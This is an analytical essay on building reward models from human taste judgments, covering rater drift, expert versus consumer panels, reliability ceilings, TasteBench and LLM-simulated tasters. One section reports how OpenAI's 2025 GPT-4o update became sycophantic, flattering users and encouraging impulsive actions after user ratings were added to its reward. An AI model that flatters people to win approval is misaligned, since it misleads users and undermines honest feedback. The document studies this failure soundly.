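A reward model trained on several months of pooled scores can attribute rater drift to the recipe. Suppose January's yogurts contained 2 percent pea protein and averaged 6.0 for creaminess, while March's contained 4 percent and averaged 6.8. Even if the entire increase came from drift, the model would learn that each extra percentage point of pea protein adds 0.4 points, and an optimizer would then add pea protein without making the yogurt creamier.

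The usual test, on a random tenth of the scores withheld from training, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that tenth contains the same drift and the model would predict it well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about testing a chatbot's reward model on labels from the annotators who supplied its training data. If the developer instead trained the model on January's scores and tested it on March's, the errors would be larger, but they could come from either drift or the new recipes.

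The remedy is to include anchor items, which raters score again in every period, and to add a date term to the model:

score = v(x) + g(t) + noise.

Here v(x) depends on the recipe and g(t) on the date. If an anchor yogurt's score also rose from 6.0 to 6.8, the model can set g to 0 for January and 0.8 for March, which attributes the increase to the date instead of the pea protein. Without the anchor, a date term doesn't help, because the protein and the date explain the scores equally well. When the model scores new recipes, the developer fixes g at one date so that the scores are on the same scale.

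Paired choices need a different date term, because a shift that raises both scores equally cancels out, just as a rater's level does. But drift can also change which features people favor, such as the length of a chatbot's answer. To detect that, the model must include a weight for length that can vary by date, and the anchors must be pairs in which one answer is longer. Small shifts take many votes to detect. If the longer answer's share of votes rises from 50 to 60 percent, the change is 1.4 standard errors with 100 independent votes in each period and 2.9 with 400.

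Text anchors don't spoil, but annotators may remember them, so a developer can rotate through a large set and replace a few at a time so that the old and new sets overlap. An old answer may also lose votes because people have grown used to better chatbots. That is a real change in preference, and a developer who wants the reward model to reflect it should set the date term to the present.

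## Comparing trained raters with ordinary consumers

A trained panel can score consistently over time and still mislead a developer about what people want to eat. Trained raters and ordinary consumers often agree on how samples differ, but much less often on which is better.

### How the samples differ

Researchers compare trained raters with ordinary consumers by having both groups describe the same products. They then calculate the RV coefficient between the two groups' maps of the products, and a coefficient of 1 means the maps match perfectly.

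*Comparison of Check-All-That-Apply (CATA), Rate-All-That-Apply (RATA), Flash Profile, Free Listing* tested four consumer methods on sweet pumpkin porridge. Consumers who ticked words on a list and rated how strongly each one applied produced the product map closest to the trained panel's (RV 0.96). Those who wrote down their own words produced the least similar map (RV 0.89). The porridges were easy to tell apart because their colors differed.

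Agreement was weaker for gluten-free crackers. In *Consumer Characterization of Commercial Gluten-Free Crackers Through Rapid Methods*, consumers produced 74 terms, the trained panel produced 44, and the RV coefficient between the two groups was 0.62. Part of the gap arose because the panel described the crackers' appearance, while consumers were told to ignore it.

Ares and Varela conclude that trained panelists do better than ordinary consumers when differences are subtle, but mainly on the kinds of product they trained with. On unfamiliar samples, they are often no better. A panel trained on ordinary yogurts may therefore lose its advantage when optimization software generates unusual ones.

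Consumers are less reliable at explaining why they dislike something. In Food Technology's *The State of Sensory Science*, Dolores Oreskovich of Nestlé Health Science gives the example of consumers who call a product too sweet when a descriptive panel's data show too much vanilla. A developer who took the complaint literally would cut the sugar instead of the vanilla.

Experience with a product also affects how people describe it, but a little training can remove much of the difference. Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Product Involvement on Panels’ Vocabulary Generation*, compared seven craft beer drinkers with eight people who didn't normally drink beer. All 11 samples were Carlsberg, ten of them with added bitterness or a malty, fruity, sulfury or hoppy flavor. Before training, the craft beer drinkers used more precise words, while the non-drinkers relied on basic tastes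 and vague terms such as "bland". The RV coefficient, which measures how similar the two groups' maps of the samples were, rose from 0.73 before training to 0.93 after four one-hour sessions.

After training, both groups had moved toward a new, shared description of the beers, which is unsurprising because they trained together and discussed what the words meant. The non-drinkers' map was hardly closer to the craft drinkers' original map (0.77) than it had been before training. The craft drinkers still named the added flavor correctly more often for most samples, but with so few people, only one of those differences was statistically significant. The study didn't measure liking, so it can't show whether the two groups would have wanted the same beer.

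### Which sample is better

The best-known evidence on liking comes from wine. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, and neither they nor the servers knew which wine was which. They rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. About 12 percent of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

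If P is the price in dollars, the fitted lines were

untrained rating = 2.337 − 0.048 ln(P),

trained rating = 1.889 + 0.090 ln(P).

The estimated ratings for a $10 wine are 2.23 from untrained tasters and 2.10 from trained ones. For a $100 wine, they are 2.12 and 2.30. On a 100-point scale, this tenfold rise in price lowers the untrained rating by about four points and raises the trained one by about seven.

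The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters enjoy expensive wine more than cheap wine was weaker (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in ratings, so they are nearly useless for predicting whether someone will like a particular bottle. The study also can't show that training changed anyone's taste, since people who already liked expensive wine may have been more likely to take a course.

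Goldstein and colleagues also cite triangle tests by Weil, in which the two wines differed roughly tenfold in price. When the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, about 41 percent of tasters picked out the odd glass, and only about half of those preferred the good vintage. That even split is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of people would pick the odd glass by guessing. About 70 percent of the correct answers were therefore probably lucky, and lucky guessers would split evenly whatever the other tasters preferred.

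Consumers may like olive oil flavors that experts penalize. Ares and Varela describe a study in which fusty, musty and rancid flavors, all official defects, increased most consumers' liking for the oil.

The same split appears in writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people compare short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors, written either by AI or by graduates of creative-writing programs. The judges, who did not know which passages were AI-written, were 28 people with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted AI are converted from the study's odds ratios.

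| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Trained writers marked down text from a prompted AI when a detector could identify it as AI-written, partly because they disliked its clichés. General readers hardly marked it down. Fine-tuning the AI removed most of the signs of AI writing, and both groups then preferred its text to the human passages. The trained writers had also written those passages, and although none of them judged their own work, they may have favored writing like theirs.

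The trained writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 for the quality of prompted text and the general readers scored 0.08. The general readers' average preference was clear, but because they agreed so little, it was a poor guide to what any one of them preferred.

A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but it had only 90 majority verdicts per group. At that sample size, a true gap of 12 points, like the one between 58 and 70 percent, would be only 1.7 standard errors, so the two results don't conflict.

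*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers one explanation for such disagreements. It models a reader's verdict as a weighted sum of the text's features, and finds that a group of mostly lay readers gives more weight to readability and varied vocabulary. In the two-stage reward h(a(x)), experts and lay readers can share the same description, a, but need different functions h.

### One spoonful or a whole pot

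Neither trained panels nor laboratory consumers taste food the way shoppers eat it. Ares and Varela list common ways of making samples uniform, such as cutting the crust off bread, melting chocolate to remove the brand's shape and serving food under red light.

Consumers in a laboratory usually take a few mouthfuls of several samples and score each one immediately. In a home-use test, they take the product home and eat normal portions at normal times, often for several days. The two tests can favor different recipes, because people may prefer a very sweet yogurt at the first spoonful but tire of it by the end of the week.

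The European Sensory Network's *New publication in FQP* (2022) analyzed 245 datasets and found that moving tests into the home didn't make the data worse, and reduced noise for some methods. This was despite the loss of control in home tests, where people may serve the food too warm or forget what they thought of it. Low noise doesn't establish that the same recipe would win both at home and in a controlled setting.

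Testing that requires the same people to try the same products in each setting. Hersleth, Ueland and colleagues used this design in *Consumer acceptance of cheese, influence of different testing conditions*. They had 87 people rate six cheeses in a laboratory, at a central location and at home. Three groups went through the settings in different orders, to separate the effect of the place from the effect of having already tasted the cheeses.

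A developer can use laboratory tests to eliminate weak recipes and home tests to choose among the rest. If the results conflict, the home result should normally count for more, because it comes closer to what buyers will do.

### How a gap opens after launch

A panel trained before launch usually checks a product against a specification, which sets a target range for each attribute based on what consumers liked at the time. Suppose a yogurt's target sourness is 5, where consumer liking peaks at 7.5, and the best rival scores 7.0 for liking. Two years later, the panel still correctly scores the yogurt's sourness as 5. But the rival has improved its recipe and now scores 7.7, shoppers have got used to milder yogurt, and many of them now eat it with fruit after dinner instead of plain at breakfast. Sales fall, and the panel's reports show no problem because the yogurt still meets its specification.

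The trained panel's description is still accurate, but the link between that description and what consumers like is out of date. A control sample won't reveal this, because the panel hasn't drifted.

*Setting up and gaining acceptance of formal sensory procedures in quality control* (Everitt and Raithatha, 2011) shows a real product tracked alongside its competitors at 19 points between December 2007 and June 2010. The aim was to keep a "sensory quality margin", a significant lead in how much consumers liked it. The product didn't always keep that lead over one competitor. Checking it only against its own specification could have missed this, because a product can lose its lead when a competitor improves.

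### Linking the panel to consumers

The remedy is to refit h regularly on samples that both groups have tested. Hough, Sánchez and colleagues (2002) fitted such links for six changes in stored milk powder in *Consumer acceptability versus trained sensory panel scores of powdered milk shelf-life defects*. For each change, they prepared nine samples of increasing strength. A trained panel scored the intensity, and 50 consumers rated how much they liked each sample and how likely they were to consume it. The researchers then found the intensity at which the milk became unacceptable.

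Two of the six attributes, caramel and cooked flavors, did not matter to consumers. Consumers liked darker milk less but would still drink it. For the other flavors, about 30 percent of consumers said they would refuse the milk at the point where liking first dropped significantly. Argentine and Uruguayan consumers reacted differently to oxidized milk, so a link fitted in one country between trained raters' scores and consumers' reactions may fail in another.

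For a yogurt, the procedure could run as follows.

1. **Choose the samples.** Include weak and strong versions of each important attribute, the current product, its main rivals and some of the optimizer's recent recipes.
2. **Test them with both groups in the same week.** The panel scores attributes, and at least 100 regular yogurt eaters score liking and say whether they would eat the sample again. Employees are convenient but risky. Ares and Varela cite a study in which people connected with food science gave answers that could have sent development in the wrong direction.
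3. **Fit the link.** Use a curve if liking could have a peak, and test it on samples left out of the fitting.
4. **Set limits.** Suppose liking falls by 0.4 points for each point of rancidity, and the developer sets the limit at the first drop that is statistically significant. If differences between a person's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 consumers can show a drop of about 0.55, which puts the limit at a rancidity of 1.4. With 200 consumers, the limit would be 0.7. A limit shouldn't depend on the size of the test, so it is better to use the alternative that Hough describes and choose a minimum acceptable liking score.
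5. **Repeat on a schedule.** Every six months might suit a yogurt, with an extra test when a rival relaunches, the product enters a new market or the optimizer moves outside the range already tested.
6. **Decide in advance what counts as failure.** Suppose the link's predictions have typically missed by 0.3 points. If nothing has changed, the root mean square error on eight samples will exceed 0.42 only about 5 percent of the time. The rule could be to repeat the test above 0.42, and to stop optimizing against the link if the second result is also too high.

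The pattern of errors helps to show what went wrong. If all eight yogurts score half a point lower than predicted, the new consumers may just score more harshly, and the ranking is still usable. If only the sour yogurts score lower, tastes have probably changed, and the developer should refit h.

### Which group should define the reward

| Part of the reward | Who defines it | What the other group contributes |
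|---|---|---|
| Defects, such as rancidity | Trained panel | Consumers show how much of the defect they notice or tolerate |
| Attributes, such as thickness | Trained panel | Consumers show which attributes affect liking |
| Liking | Consumers who use the product | The panel's descriptions help to explain the scores |

Defects are the hardest thing to assess with consumers instead of trained raters, because consumers may not notice a defect or may even like it. Ares and Varela, who otherwise favor wider use of consumer panels, think these panels could probably never replace trained ones in quality control. Assembling 100 people to approve every batch would also be impractical.

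Defects work better as limits than as penalties. The optimizer then maximizes

h(a(x)), subject to d<sub>k</sub>(x) ≤ c<sub>k</sub> for every defect k,

where d<sub>k</sub>(x) is the predicted strength of the defect and c<sub>k</sub> is the most the developer will allow. With a penalty, enough added sugar could make up for a rancid flavor. With a limit, it can't.

The developer still has to justify each limit. Rancidity is a sign that fat has broken down, which is a reason to limit it whatever people say about the taste. Consumer responses in the milk study did not justify a limit on cooked flavor, and a panel that rejected milk for it might have been enforcing its own preference.

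### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI had to choose in April 2025 between favorable ratings from users and the doubts of some expert testers.

OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning, using a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

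Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The results of both looked good. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step known informally as a "vibe check". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no launch test for it, and it decided to trust the users' response.

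The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, and training encourages it.

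The company called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is like judging an everyday drink by the first sip. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The testers in this episode, which is often seen as a victory for experts, were closer to the coffee and wine experts whom Ares and Varela describe than to a trained panel. Those experts know a product well but judge it individually and without a shared scale. A comment like "slightly off" is hard to weigh against A/B test results. If the testers had scored flattery from 0 to 10 against reference answers, they might have reported a rise from 3 to 7, and a limit of 4 would have blocked the launch. OpenAI has since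 added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers.

### Expert and crowd labels for chatbots

Expert and ordinary raters also disagree about individual chatbot answers, though averaging can hide this. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair.

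The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. A second dataset gave similar results.

Not all of the 9.2 percent reflects expertise, because two pairs of crowd workers would sometimes choose opposite winners too. The matching rankings also don't show that the choice of raters never matters. Changing the group of raters altered the models' win rates by about 2 percentage points, which is too little to reorder models that are far apart. But Jha estimates that the same changes would alter the order of a 10-model ranking 86 percent of the time.

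A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the choice of raters could affect it even when the rankings match. Jha didn't train a reward model, but did test three language models as judges. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who replaces expert raters with an AI judge may therefore move closer to crowd opinion without realizing it.

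### Expert taste and immediate approval

Experts' standards can be parochial, which is the argument against letting them define the reward. A wine model trained only on ratings from trained tasters would steer most drinkers toward bottles they enjoy slightly less and pay far more for. Experts may also have learned to dislike things that don't bother other people, such as a cliché or a cooked flavor.

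Immediate approval can be a poor guide because people often judge before they know what matters. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a response encouraging them to quit their job hasn't yet lived with the result, and someone who likes a rancid oil may not know that it is stale. Overruling them isn't necessarily snobbery, since they might change their minds if they knew more.

When consumers and trained raters disagree, developers can test whether the consumers' preference holds up by giving them the missing information or more time. If olive oil buyers still prefer a fusty oil after learning what causes the flavor, the experts' objection looks more like convention. If they switch, their first rating was a poor guide to what they wanted. But information can also change the experience itself. In an experiment described by Goldstein and colleagues, people who learned before drinking that their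 beer contained vinegar rated it lower than people who learned after drinking but before rating it. The buyers should therefore taste first, learn about the defect and then taste again, while a comparison group tastes twice without the information.

The equivalent for a chatbot that gives advice is to ask users for a rating the same day and another a month later. Fewer users will give the later rating, and it will partly reflect luck, because good advice can turn out badly. It is still better evidence about flattery, which is most persuasive when people first hear it.

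## Testing a reward model against the limits of human agreement

Once developers have decided whose judgments should define the reward, they test the model on judgments it hasn't seen. Suppose it predicts which of two yogurts a panel liked more, and it is right 66 percent of the time. Even a perfect model would get some pairs wrong, because tasters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier scores. To interpret the 66 percent, developers need to know how well guessing, a single taster and a small panel would do on the same pairs. They also need the reliability ceiling, which is the highest accuracy that noise in the human scores allows.

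### How weak agreement can give a stable ranking

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>.

In the simplest version for numerical scores, D<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same sample, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data. If these are 3.69 and 4.00, alpha is 0.08. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that two scores for the same yogurt are no closer than two scores picked at random.

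Alpha can be low even when people have the same tastes. If the yogurts are nearly identical, most of the variation in scores is noise, so even careful tasters will have an alpha near zero.

Split-half reliability measures how stable the panel's average is. An analyst divides the raters at random into two groups, averages each group's scores and checks how well the two sets of averages match.

The same data can have a low alpha and a high split-half reliability. Roughly speaking, alpha is the share of the variation in individual scores that reflects something the raters have in common. The rest, 1 − α, differs from person to person, and averaging over k people shrinks it to (1 − α)/k. The expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k people is therefore

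R<sub>k</sub> = α/(α + (1 − α)/k),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With an alpha of 0.077, it gives the following values.

| People in each panel | Correlation between the two panels' averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.89 |

At this alpha, two panels of 100 people produce nearly the same ranking, even though two individuals hardly agree. The ranking is an average, so even when it is very stable it can hide groups of people with opposite tastes.

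### TasteBench

Thomas and colleagues worked out these reference points for *TasteBench*. Their data come from NECTAR, an initiative that runs large tastings of alternatives to animal products. Omnivores tasted 121 plant-based meats, and both omnivores and vegetarians tasted 94 dairy alternatives, producing more than 21,000 evaluations. At least 100 people rated each product. The test pairs products within each of 24 categories, such as burgers or cream cheese, for a total of 935 pairs. For each pair, a model has to predict which product tasters rated, on average, as more similar to the animal product it imitates.

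Alpha was 0.077, and two panelists put a pair of products in the same order only 54.7 percent of the time. The researchers also compared each panelist with the average of the others, using only products the panelist had tasted. Tests of the principal odor map used a similar comparison.

| Source of the ranking | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | – |
| Median panelist | 65.0% | – |
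| Best model, on the pairs panelists rated | 66.1% | 60.4–71.6% |
| Panel of three | 68.5% | 64.0–72.5% |
| Panel of five | 72.5% | 68.6–76.0% |
| Split-half reliability | 82.5% | – |

The model's interval includes the scores of both the median panelist and the panel of three, so the data don't show that the model is better than a typical taster or worse than a panel of three.

On all 935 pairs, the best model scored 68.3 percent, with an interval of 65.4 to 74.0 percent. Thomas and colleagues say this matches a panel of about two people. That comparison is weaker because the panelists' 65 percent comes only from pairs they had rated, while the model's score includes other pairs that may be easier.

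The model's accuracy also varies widely between foods. It got 83 percent of the 153 milk pairs right, compared with about 65 percent of the other 782 pairs. It got six of the 15 yogurt pairs right, which is no better than guessing, though 15 pairs are too few to show much.

The best model is a weighted combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Bradley–Terry model. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model from Google, judged products from their ingredients and photographs and scored 65.4 percent alone. The Bradley–Terry model was trained on the products' ingredients, nutrients, chemistry and photographs and scored 61.0 percent.

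A developer who will have people taste a shortlist may care more about whether it includes the best product. The model that did best on that test was a version of Bradley–Terry with separate weights for meat and dairy groups, shrunk toward a common set. Its top three included the true best product in 16 of 24 categories, or 67 percent, compared with 13 for the combined model and about nine expected from guessing. The gap of three categories could easily be chance. The 68.3 and 67 percent figures come from different models, so quoting them together would wrongly suggest that one model achieved both.

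Thomas and colleagues also estimate what such a model is worth as a filter. If a developer keeps the 5 percent of candidates with the highest predictions, the expected improvement in their average similarity score is

2.06 × (spread of true scores/average score) × correlation between predicted and true scores.

For burgers, the relative spread is 0.19 and the correlation is 0.81, which gives an improvement of 32 percent. But burgers are one of the model's best categories. The average correlation across the 24 categories is 0.37, which would cut the improvement to 14 percent. In five categories, including yogurt, the correlation is negative. The formula also assumes that the candidates vary as much as products already on sale.

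### Is 82.5 percent really the ceiling?

The split-half figure measures agreement between two noisy halves of the panel. A perfect model would have no noise of its own, and the test would compare it with the full panel, which is more reliable than either half. Its accuracy should therefore be higher than that figure.

Thomas and colleagues don't specify whether 0.825 is a correlation or a share of pairs. If it is a correlation between half-panels, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the full panel at 2 × 0.825/(1 + 0.825) = 0.90. The panel's correlation with the true underlying scores is the square root of that, or 0.95. When both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of r means that they put

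1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of pairs in the same order. For r = 0.95, that is 90 percent.

If 0.825 is instead the share of pairs that the two halves rank in the same order, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 91 percent. If it is a correlation that the researchers had already adjusted to the size of the full panel, the ceiling is 86 percent. All three estimates are above 82.5 percent. The best model's 66.1 percent is halfway from guessing to a ceiling of 82.5 percent, but only 40 percent of the way to a ceiling of 90 percent.

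Human agreement sets the ceiling for a model that has all the relevant information. The ceiling is lower for a model given only ingredients and a photograph. Nobody knows how much lower, so a low score doesn't show whether the developer needs a better model or better data about the food.

### Chemistry and brand names

Thomas and colleagues tried to improve the data by adding better chemical information. They tested three models that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or none of these, with accuracies of 90.4, 89.4 and 84.2 percent on 2,254 test molecules. They then used each model's internal representation of molecules as an input for ranking foods. The combined food model scored 67.3, 68.3 and 68.4 percent respectively, so the most accurate molecule classifier gave no advantage.

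This probably has several causes. The molecular test partly measures how well a model recognizes sweetness, since 65 percent of its molecules are sweet and only six are umami, the savory taste that matters so much in meat. The food model used chemical data from only the three heaviest ingredients, which probably left out many flavorings and spices. Taste labels for single molecules also don't describe texture, smell, or how ingredients interact.

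A language model might instead do well by recognizing a brand and recalling its reputation. The researchers searched Gemini's written reasoning and found that it identified a specific product in 12.5 percent of pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs was 4 points higher, which wasn't statistically significant. Those pairs also seemed easier, because the Bradley–Terry model, which can't recognize brands, did better on them too.

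The researchers then told Gemini to ignore brands. Gemini mentioned brands in 1.7 percent of pairs, down from 10.8 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, from 63.9 to 63.4 percent. This is fairly good evidence that brand recognition doesn't explain the result, although a model can use a product's reputation without mentioning it.

This check also showed that about 29 percent of the model's choices changed between an earlier run and a later one with the same prompt. If the researchers had compared the new instructions with the earlier run, they would have found a significant drop of 2.8 points and wrongly blamed it on the loss of brand knowledge.

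### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Accuracy also depends on which pairs a test includes. TasteBench uses every pair within a category, however close. In their 2025 study of language models and sustainable food, Thomas and colleagues used only pairs with a statistically significant difference, which should have made the task easier. Even so, o1-preview, the best model overall, was right about overall satisfaction only 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a rule that favored fat and salt. On the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, the model's accuracy rose to 81 percent and the rule's rose to 86 percent.

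The models did about as well at predicting which of two similar recipes had the higher rating on a recipe website, with the best model scoring 64 percent. They were least accurate when both recipes were vegetarian, and when one recipe contained meat, they chose it more often than people did. In another experiment, people ordered from a hypothetical restaurant's menu without eating anything. The best model was right 73 percent of the time about which dish people would order more often, perhaps because the people, like the model, were judging from the menu alone.

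Language models may be more useful for suggesting what to try next. In the same study, 20 food scientists judged plans that used panel feedback to improve plant-based products. They estimated that working with o1-preview would save 45 percent of their time, compared with 22 percent for working with another food scientist. Nobody made the revised products to test whether they were better.

The limit set by human agreement also depends on which pairs are tested. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test kept only judgments they were highly confident in. Estimated human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs was 77 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way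 because there were so few pairs. On unfiltered pairs, where people agree less, 60 percent would be a better result.

The highest accuracy a chatbot reward model could reach is often unknown. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy against 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, after dropping ties. A model can't match every vote when people disagree. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A, always choosing A matches 70 percent of votes, and no model can do better. A developer can estimate this limit by collecting several votes on at least some of the pairs of answers. Even a score near the limit wouldn't show how the model behaves when a second system is optimized to earn high scores from it.

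### Errors without a human benchmark

A model's errors are hard to interpret without knowing how much human scores vary. In a study of cooked dishes by Tagkopoulos and colleagues, the corrected model missed the trained panel's scores by an average of 7.3 points out of 100, excluding bitterness. We can't tell whether that is good without knowing how far apart two trained panels would be on the same dish, and the researchers compared their models with one another rather than with a second panel. The model's average error for bitterness looks small at 0.9 points, but almost every dish scored 3 or less, so guessing 2 every time would have missed by only 1.1.

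The researchers first applied formulas from materials science to taste. These formulas calculate upper and lower limits on a property of a mixture, such as stiffness, from the properties of its parts. Across 70 recipes and five tastes, 77 percent of the panel's scores were above the upper limit, including 97 percent of the saltiness scores and 93 percent of the sweetness scores.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues attribute these errors to cooking and processing, which probably don't fully explain them. The panel's average saltiness score was 29.8, more than five times the predicted 5.6, but boiling off half the water only doubles the liquid's salt concentration.

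Averaging by weight is also a poor model of saltiness. The pea soup was about 1 percent salt. Even if pure salt had the maximum score of 100, the salt would add just one point to the average, yet soup with that much salt tastes distinctly salty. A panel could separate the two explanations by scoring uncooked mixtures such as salad dressings. If the formula underestimates their saltiness too, cooking isn't the only problem.

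To predict each of the same 70 recipes, the corrected model was trained on the other 69. All the panel scores came from one Dutch database, so the 7.3-point error may not hold for other cuisines or panels.

### Language models as simulated tasters

A more ambitious use of language models is to replace the panel. A developer describes a person to the model, asks it to answer as that person would, and repeats this for hundreds of imaginary consumers. These simulated panels can predict average ratings fairly well but are much worse at reproducing the differences between people.

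The strongest evidence for them comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025). It used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. When the researchers asked a language model for a number directly, it nearly always answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. Yet its occasional 2s and 4s were enough to rank the products fairly well.

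The researchers then had the model write a short statement about whether it would buy the product. A second model compared the meaning of that statement with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted the similarities into probabilities for each rating. With GPT-4o, this raised the match between the simulated and real spread of ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated average ratings correlated with the products' real averages 90 percent as strongly as two halves of the human sample correlated with each other.

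That 90 percent figure has the same problem as TasteBench's ceiling. If the two halves correlate at 0.7, a perfect prediction would correlate at √0.7, or 0.84, with either half, which is 120 percent of the supposed maximum. The realistic spread also doesn't show that the simulated people differ from one another. The method turns each statement into a range of ratings, so identical simulated people could still produce a wide spread.

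Maier and colleagues also tested the model without descriptions of the people it was simulating. The simulated ratings then matched the real spread even better, at 0.91, but the score for ranking products fell from 92 to 50 percent. A realistic spread of ratings therefore doesn't show that a simulated panel can tell good products from bad ones. Nobody in these surveys used the products, so the results only cover reactions to a description, which a language model can read as well as a person can.

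A further problem with food is that the model has never eaten any. *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* reports that ChatGPT gave mostly positive reviews of imaginary brownies, including ones made with worm meal or fish oil, and suggests that this may be because most writing about food is favorable. A reward model trained on such reviews would be unlikely to penalize fish oil in a brownie recipe.

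Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, found a similar bias toward liking in simulated musical tastes. They had three language models answer as each of 9,249 people from an American survey, which produced 554,940 simulated respondents. These respondents liked too many genres and had the wrong combinations of tastes. Their answers also exaggerated the differences between men and women and between racial groups, so a developer who looked for preference segments in such data would find stereotypes.

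Giving a language model more detail about a person doesn't necessarily help it predict that person's preferences. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that detailed descriptions of the original participants produced nearly the same design preferences as generic descriptions. In *One stout to rule them all* (2026), language models received a short account of each beer judge's preferences and a list of the beers, but none could accurately pick out the judges' favorites. Most were small models that run on a home computer, and the larger ones did better.

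Running a model repeatedly is not a substitute for asking more people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) asked people and a model to rate someone's ability from a sentence. In some conditions, the model gave the same answer every time, even on a setting meant to add variety. According to the paper, repeated runs vary around one fixed judgment, whereas people vary because they interpret things differently.

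A developer could add random noise to a model's ratings until their overall spread matched that of human ratings, but the noise wouldn't match which items people disagree about. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared human and model ratings of tweets and found that the model's ratings varied less overall, and that the tweets on which they varied most weren't reliably the ones that divided people. A yogurt model with the same problem would fail to distinguish a recipe that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate.

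Split-half reliability, which measures how well two halves of a panel agree, can't detect an error that both halves share. Suppose a developer simulates a panel by running a language model 100 times, and the model rates a yogurt half a point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The panel's average has a standard error of only 0.02, but it is still about half a point too high. The two halves would also have almost the same average. The developer therefore has to check the panel's averages, and its predictions of which recipes divide people, against ratings from people who have eaten the food.

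## Optimizing in rounds with people judging each result

A model that predicts people's ratings imperfectly can still help a developer if people judge its suggestions before it makes more. Bayesian optimization is a way to run these rounds when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It treats the score as an unknown function of the recipe and uses every result to choose the next recipe to try.

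### Choosing the next trial

*Suggesting Cooking Recipes Through Simulation and Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes the basic loop. Someone cooks a recipe, a jury of experts scores it, and the algorithm uses the score to suggest the next recipe. It does this with a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives every possible recipe a predicted score and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. A recipe similar to one that people have tasted gets a predicted score close to that recipe's score, and a small standard deviation.

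Suppose a developer is deciding how much sugar to put in a yogurt, from 4 to 10 percent. Before anyone tastes it, the model predicts a liking score of 5 for every amount, with a standard deviation of 1. A panel then gives the yogurt with 4 percent sugar a score of 6.5. If panel scores have a noise variance of 0.25 and liking changes fairly smoothly with sugar, the model's predictions change as follows.

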